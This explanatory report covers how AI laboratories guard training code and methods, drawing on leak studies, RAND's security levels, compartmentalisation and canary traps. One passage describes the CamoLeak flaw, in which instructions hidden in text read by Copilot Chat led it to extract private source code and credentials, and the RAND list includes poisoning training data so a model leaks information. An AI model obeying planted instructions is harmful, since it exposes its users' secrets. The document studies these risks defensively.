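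Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2024) surveyed firms and workers and found that employers tend to use either a confidentiality agreement alone or a package that adds a non-compete and bans on recruiting colleagues or approaching clients. If workers with the full package copied fewer files, a researcher could not tell which clause was responsible. The clauses might not be responsible at all, since a company that is careful with contracts is probably also careful about access to its code.

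From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) compared reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, before and after the laws. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the final figures, which draw on millions of reviews. After the laws, average ratings fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on their employers' faults but no more on their employers' good points. They also became less likely to hide identifying details.

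The effects were stronger in industries that use more of these agreements, which makes it less likely that reviewers were only responding to the wider public discussion of harassment at the time. If the laws caused the entire rise, the old rules had kept people from posting about one in five of the mentions of harassment they wanted to post (24 of every 124). But the three states also strengthened protection against retaliation, which may explain some of the rise.

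In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) similarly found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements that covered misconduct, newspapers and other business-news outlets published more about the affected companies, and their coverage was more negative. The increase was mostly in articles on legal issues and social responsibility.

Confidentiality agreements keep some people quiet, but it is less clear that they would deter someone from copying a training script. Reviewers post in public and gain little from it, whereas an engineer who copies a script does so in private, thinks she probably won't be caught, and may be paid for what it contains. The studies are stronger evidence for the worry that these agreements discourage safety reporting, since a researcher who wants to warn the public is in much the same position as the reviewers.

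### An experiment that counted leaks

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, measured leaks by giving people something confidential and watching whether they passed it on. In 2023 they worked with two investment firms to offer short contracts to almost 14,000 freelance recruiters. The experiment went as follows:

1. The first firm offered each recruiter $25 or $60 an hour, at random, to assess eight job applicants' résumés. Every contract contained a confidentiality agreement. Some also had a non-compete, either displayed on page one or placed on page seven, again at random.
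2. About four weeks after a recruiter finished, a competing firm offered her $27 or $62 an hour to find candidates for a similar job. The easiest way to do this was to send in the first firm's résumés.
3. About four weeks later, the first firm reminded everyone of their obligations, and the second firm repeated its interest.

The researchers had planted markers in the résumés by making small changes to the text, so they could recognise a leaked one even if a recruiter might have found the same candidate independently.

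About 4% of the 1,646 recruiters who finished the first job, or roughly 66 people, passed on at least one of its résumés, far fewer than a panel of experts had forecast. Some recruiters never took the second job and so had no occasion to leak anything. Of the recruiters without a non-compete, 64% took the second job before the reminder and about 3% shared a résumé in that time, or roughly one in twenty of those who took the job.

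Before the reminder, offering freelancers $62 instead of $27 raised the share who leaked by about four percentage points, as much as the overall average. Competitors offer AI researchers far larger sums, but researchers also have much more to lose than a freelancer on a one-hour job.

Non-competes had no detectable effect on leaking. After the reminder, however, they cut the number who worked for the competitor by 36% when displayed on page one and by 52% when placed on page seven. Cowgill and colleagues say they can rule out even small effects on leaking. That is fair in absolute terms, but leaks were so rare that a large relative effect is still possible. Their estimate is compatible with signing a non-compete displayed on page one reducing leaking by 1.5 percentage points, half of the 3% who leaked without one.

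They also suggest that confidentiality agreements alone can protect secrets. The experiment can't show this, because every recruiter signed one. Without the agreement, the share might still have been 4%, or it might have been 20%. Testing the agreement's effect would have required giving some recruiters a contract without it.

The recruiters hardly read what they signed. Half of those who opened a contract with the non-compete on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The non-compete changed behaviour only after the first firm sent a reminder. Confidentiality clauses might work the same way. Among recruiters without a non-compete, about 3% leaked before the reminder and 1% afterwards. But everyone received the reminder, and by then fewer were working for the second firm, so the fall may have had other causes.

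Résumés are also very different from source code. An engineer knows that her training script took months to develop, while a recruiter may see little harm in recommending the same applicant twice. And the first firm had agreed never to sue anyone, so nobody in the experiment saw a colleague get into trouble.

### Asking people whether they took files

Surveys of workers give much higher numbers. In 2009, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 945 Americans who had lost or left a job within the past year, and 59% admitted keeping company data. In a later Ponemon survey of 3,317 people in six countries, published in 2013, about half of those who had recently changed or lost jobs said they had kept confidential data, and 40% planned to use it in a new job. About 42% did not think it was a crime to reuse a company's source code elsewhere without permission.

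Symantec, which sold software to stop employees from taking data, paid for both surveys. The questions were also broad. In 2009 people had most often kept email lists, and someone who kept an old contact list counted the same as someone who kept a product design. Keeping a file is also different from giving it to a competitor, as the recruiters did. The survey figure of 50% and the experimental figure of 4% could therefore both be right.

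Estimates of the cost of theft vary even more. Almeling and colleagues collected estimates dating from around 2000 that range from $45 billion to $300 billion a year for American companies. These estimates use different definitions and methods, and companies can't value their losses if they don't know what was taken.

### What a test at an AI company would need

This research barely covers AI laboratories. Png's data on research spending end in 1998, Contigiani and colleagues' data end in 2003, and the court decisions end in 2008. The 2023 experiment used recruiters. None of these researchers tested what reduces leaks of training code.

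A laboratory could run part of the test itself. It could give a random half of its departing staff a personal reminder of their agreement, with examples of what they may not take, while the rest get only the usual paperwork. It would then search both groups' logs for copied files.

The difficulty is getting a large enough sample. If 4% of departing employees normally take files and the reminder halves this to 2%, the laboratory would need about 1,140 departing employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Several companies would probably have to pool their results, and each would have to tell the others, or a trusted outsider, how often its staff had taken files.

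## Expert assessments of how AI know-how leaks

Nobody has measured how often AI laboratories lose training code or methods, so companies that want to protect theirs rely largely on expert judgement. The most detailed assessment is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., RAND, July 2026).

### Earlier work on weights and methods

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. From the second level up, a company keeps weights only on servers and never on laptops, a rule it can't easily apply to training code.

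In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that April, argued in *Situational Awareness* that methods needed protection sooner than weights, because laboratories would work out how to build much more powerful systems years before they trained them. His impression as an insider was that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that a spy could learn a lot at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't check the prediction because a stolen method leaves few public traces.

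Aschenbrenner still thought the secrets could be protected. He estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough. He also pointed to trading firms, which keep their strategies private even though an employee could reportedly give one away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is imperfect because trading firms often use long non-competes, which California does not enforce.

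### How RAND gathered its judgements

Twenty experts took part in RAND's 2026 study, ten of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Most worked in security, including three who specialised in how spies recruit and manipulate people. RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the five classes of adversary from the 2024 report, which range from an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days to a state that can give 1,000 specialists several years and up to $1 billion. For each kind of attack, the experts answered yes or no to whether an adversary could carry it out and whether defences could stop it. The researchers combined the answers into two ratings on a five-point scale and compared them to get a "gap score".

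If 18 of the 20 experts thought a criminal group could bribe an employee, but only six thought the measures at the corresponding security level would prevent it, that level would seem too weak. The researchers used such gaps to adjust the levels, then asked for comments from the participants and from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The ratings show whether experts think an attack is possible, not how often it happens. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts gets the same "yes" as one that works every time. The panel is also small, so if 16 of its 20 members said yes, the share in a large group of similar experts could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. RAND does not print the scores, so readers can't tell which judgements were close.

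The experts' backgrounds also affected their answers. Most experts from intelligence work considered shielded buildings and soundproof rooms essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money. A panel with more AI researchers might have given more weight to the effect on research.

### What the experts worried about

RAND's list has 44 attack methods in nine categories. The researchers carried over 38 from the report on weights and added six:

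- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting a camera or microphone inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information

The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, and staff who can be tricked into giving access, or use malicious code in shared software packages. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. For example, an attacker doesn't need to break a company's encryption if an engineer has posted the key on GitHub. The experts considered hardware tampering much harder for weak adversaries because it requires access to factories or shipments.

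These judgements fit the known cases, such as xAI's exposed keys, but the experts may already have had some of those cases in mind. The Claude Code leak is slightly better evidence, because it happened ten months after the workshop and resulted from a simple packaging mistake.

Participants consistently gave the highest priority to attacks that work through people, such as bribes, threats, romantic approaches and job applicants trained by a foreign intelligence service. Staff can also leak information without meaning to. At a conference, a researcher might answer someone's friendly technical questions because openness is normal in her field and she doesn't realise that a detail is valuable. Her confidentiality agreement forbids the disclosure, but can prevent it only if she recognises the detail as confidential.

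AI tools can also leak information. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code to an engineer who has no permission to read the original. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated a flaw called CamoLeak in GitHub's assistant Copilot Chat. An attacker could extract source code and credentials from a victim's private repositories by hiding instructions in text that the assistant would read.

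### Why a short idea is hard to guard

One way to protect model weights is to limit how fast data can leave the network. At 1.2 megabytes per second, a three-terabyte weights file takes about 29 days to send, but two megabytes of training code takes less than two seconds. The limit also doesn't stop someone from explaining an idea in a 30-minute phone call.

Training code is still easier to guard than the idea behind it. Nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines, so a thief has to use a device or connection that the company may be watching. Someone can also pass on a short idea in conversation, photograph it on a whiteboard or glimpse it on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and in about half within 15 minutes. The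 experiment shows how easy it is to see confidential information, but it was not about AI research and did not test how easily a visitor could understand a training method.

An idea's value also depends little on its size. The workshop participants said, for example, that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A company therefore can't assume that its most valuable secrets are large enough to be hard to steal.

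### Where agreements and monitoring fit in

The 2026 report has its own five levels for algorithmic insights. A company at any level above the first also has everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | Main additions | Agreements, departures and leak tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Software that detects attacks on important devices | Confidentiality agreement that names algorithmic insights |
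| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Formal exit procedure |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal divisions between projects, controls on outgoing data, insider-threat programme | Separate agreement for each division |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 specialists and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each division, two-person access, publication review | Traceable copies and "canary traps" |
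| 5 | A state's top-priority operation | Isolated buildings, government-vetted staff, no remote work | No new measure of this kind |

At level 1, the confidentiality agreement appears only in the detailed appendix, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it complements technical controls but does not replace them. At level 2, the exit procedure includes recovering devices and data as usual, promptly cancelling the person's access, and reminding her of her continuing duties. Only level 3 is meant to stop insiders. In RAND's assessment, then, a signed agreement and a careful exit procedure are not enough to stop an employee who is determined to take something.

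The separate agreements at level 3 give each area of work a codeword and state what its staff may share outside that area. This makes vague definitions less of a problem, since an engineer can see which rules apply to her project.

RAND's lists do not include searching public repositories for leaked code. The researchers may have left it out because such searches start only after the code is public, and they aimed to stop adversaries from getting it. But credential scanning would help against exposed credentials, one of the weaknesses they thought even amateurs could exploit.

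The closest measure is the canary trap at level 4, in which the company gives each reader a slightly different version of a sensitive document and watches for those versions elsewhere. For example, if a training recipe has six settings that barely affect the result, and each can take either of two values, the company can make 64 versions, enough for 40 readers to have one each. If a version appears in public, the company knows whose copy leaked, although someone else may have stolen it from that person.

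A canary trap survives a rewrite of the code if the settings stay the same, unlike a canary string in a comment. The company still has to find the leaked version, which it can't do if a competitor keeps it in a private experiment log.

### Dividing information by need

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive information into areas and giving each person access only to those she needs. Its researchers illustrate this with an invented company where Dr Chen, who selects training data, wants to know how the mixture of data affects the efficiency of a secret training recipe.

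With no protection, when an employee needs information from a recipe, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the employee downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, the employee's manager asks the recipe's team leader, who sends a summary of what the employee needs.

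At level 3, the two teams have codewords, and a researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The company's system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the teams have never exchanged material before. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Dr Chen's copy has a hidden marker that identifies it as hers.

At level 5, the person requesting a summary doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her request through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, and a security officer checks it. Staff, always in pairs, then carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

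The example is a little too neat, because the most valuable thing about a recipe may be how its efficiency depends on the data. In the earlier example of a script with four secret data proportions, a summary useful to Dr Chen would nearly reveal those proportions.

Compartmentalisation reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they can read. If n of them can read a recipe, the chance that it leaks within a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 63% if all 1,000 can read it, 9.5% if 100 can, and 3% if 30 can.

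If the company instead splits its secrets into ten areas of 100 people each, the chance that at least one area leaks is still 63%, but most such leaks would expose only a tenth of the secrets. In practice the risk is uneven, because adversaries will target the people with access to the best material.

### Controls on access, copying and publication

Other measures limit what people can do with the material they are allowed to see. At level 3, administrators receive special access for a particular task, and it expires automatically. At level 4, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone.

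At level 3, the company also controls outgoing data by banning personal devices and memory sticks for this work, restricting screenshots, and running data loss prevention software. Google had such software too, but Ding got documents past it by changing their form. Level 4 addresses this with file tainting, in which the operating system marks a sensitive file and anything made from it. If an engineer copies a paragraph from a marked file into a new document, that document is marked too, and the system blocks her from sending it to her personal account. She could still photograph the screen with her phone, so at level 4 the company also keeps phones out of certain rooms and screens people as they leave.

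RAND's level 4 requires a review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Level 2 forbids putting credentials in code that customers can see. RAND's measures for protecting insights do not include checking software packages for leftover debugging files, a check that would have prevented the Claude Code leak.

An insider-threat programme looks for signs that an employee may be copying material or under outside pressure. At level 3, software learns each person's normal behaviour and flags large changes, such as when an engineer who usually opens 20 files a day opens 2,000. The company also screens new staff and randomly checks desks and devices. Level 4 adds compulsory holidays, so that a colleague takes over the absent employee's work and may notice something wrong.

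*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the commercial background checks that most technology companies use as inadequate against foreign recruitment and other insider threats, and suggests government security clearances or something similar. Vetting would do little to prevent accidental leaks, since loyal engineers can also choose the wrong settings by mistake.

### The costs of tighter security

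Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption, and think many AI developers may already meet them. Level 3 would noticeably restrict daily work, but defence contractors already operate in a similar way. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory works. At level 5, staff could not work on secret methods from home, would need permission to travel to risky places and might have to live on site. Access would be limited to people with clearance from a single country, which would exclude many foreign researchers.

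Compartmentalisation also makes it harder to combine ideas. At level 5, a researcher in one of the most sensitive areas can't work in another at the same time, even though a new training method may depend on both the data and the model's design. She may also spend months on an approach that another team has already found useless.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) judged that AI companies were below the third level of RAND's security scale for model weights, the level meant to stop insiders. It also predicted that very strict security would severely affect recruitment, retention and research speed. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that lost productivity already discourages companies from adopting many security measures, and calls the protection of algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped". No one has compared the output of similar laboratories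 with different levels of security, so the claims about these effects are also a matter of judgement.

*Situational Awareness* argues that a 10% slowdown hurts a laboratory only if its competitors don't slow down too. If every American laboratory accepted the delay, the country would keep 90% of its progress as a lead over China instead of losing all of it to theft.

This comparison assumes that everything leaks without the new measures and nothing leaks with them. Suppose instead that half of all discoveries leak now. A laboratory that makes 100 discoveries a year keeps 50 to itself. With a 10% slowdown it makes 90, so it keeps more than 50 only if the share that leaks falls below about 44%. Cutting leaks to 20% would easily justify the slowdown, since the laboratory would keep 72 discoveries, but cutting them only to 47% would not.

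Experts also disagree about whether the strictest measures would work. According to a passage from the 2024 RAND report quoted in *Implications of the AI security gap*, some experts thought the third level would be enough against every adversary, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### The case for sharing methods

Secrecy also disadvantages everyone outside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. For most of that time, the leading laboratories published their main methods. RAND's examples of valuable insights, including the transformer and the standard technique for training chatbots on human preferences, come from published papers. Companies that now keep their methods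 secret built their products on this published work.

Publication lets other people find mistakes and improve a method, and it keeps laboratories from separately solving the same problem. It also spreads methods that make models safer or cheaper to run. During the Cold War, some people argued that a country gains more from its scientists' openness than it loses to rivals who read their work, because secrecy slows its own research most.

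Physicists had a similar argument in 1939, when Leo Szilard and others wanted to withhold results on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. Niels Bohr replied that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". The physicists eventually kept their results secret, and *Situational Awareness* treats this as a model for AI. But unlike fission research, which had one overriding military use, most training methods improve models for every purpose.

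The argument for openness is weakest for methods that would mainly help someone build a weapon, or would let a small group make a public model much more dangerous at little cost. RAND's researchers take no position on which insights companies should share. They say it is contested whether the spread of general improvements helps or harms society, even when it clearly hurts the company that made them.

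Better security could also make competition more intense. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan suggests that companies and countries have more reason to race if nobody can steal what the winner builds. Supporters of secrecy reply that a secure lead gives the leader time to be careful. Either could be true, depending on how close the competitors are and whether the leader uses the time to be careful.

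### What companies have promised to protect

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice sets out some security expectations for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on August 2, 2026.

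Signatories to the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice promise adequate protection for their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the protection of unreleased model weights, along with measures against network intrusions and insider threats. The Code of Practice is meant to prevent a stolen model from harming the public, not to protect a company's lead. The same network and staff controls may also help protect training code, but neither summary lists a separate duty to protect it.

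The laboratories also promise stronger security for more capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that a 2026 document from Anthropic and 2025 documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take this approach, and that all three companies say they protect against insiders as well as outsiders. Using published sources like these rather than an inspection, the paper describes a plausible level of security for a leading company, including limits on outgoing data, approval by several people for the most sensitive material, and automatic detection of unusual activity.

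Several of these measures would work better for weights than for code. Limits on outgoing data hardly delay the theft of a training script, and requiring several people to approve access is impractical for code that hundreds of engineers change every day. A company can therefore keep its promises about weights while its training code remains easy to copy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside auditors could misjudge a company's security if they looked only at how well it secures its products, because the same company may protect its trade secrets badly. It says that at least two leading AI companies have had research stolen, and that many similar cases are probably not publicly known.

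Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that voluntary cooperation would burden AI companies least but leave security uneven. Legally binding standards with inspections would provide the most protection but cost industry the most, and very strict ones could keep small firms out of the market. The standards would have to name training code separately to cover it, since a company could pass an inspection of its model weights without changing how its engineers handle code.
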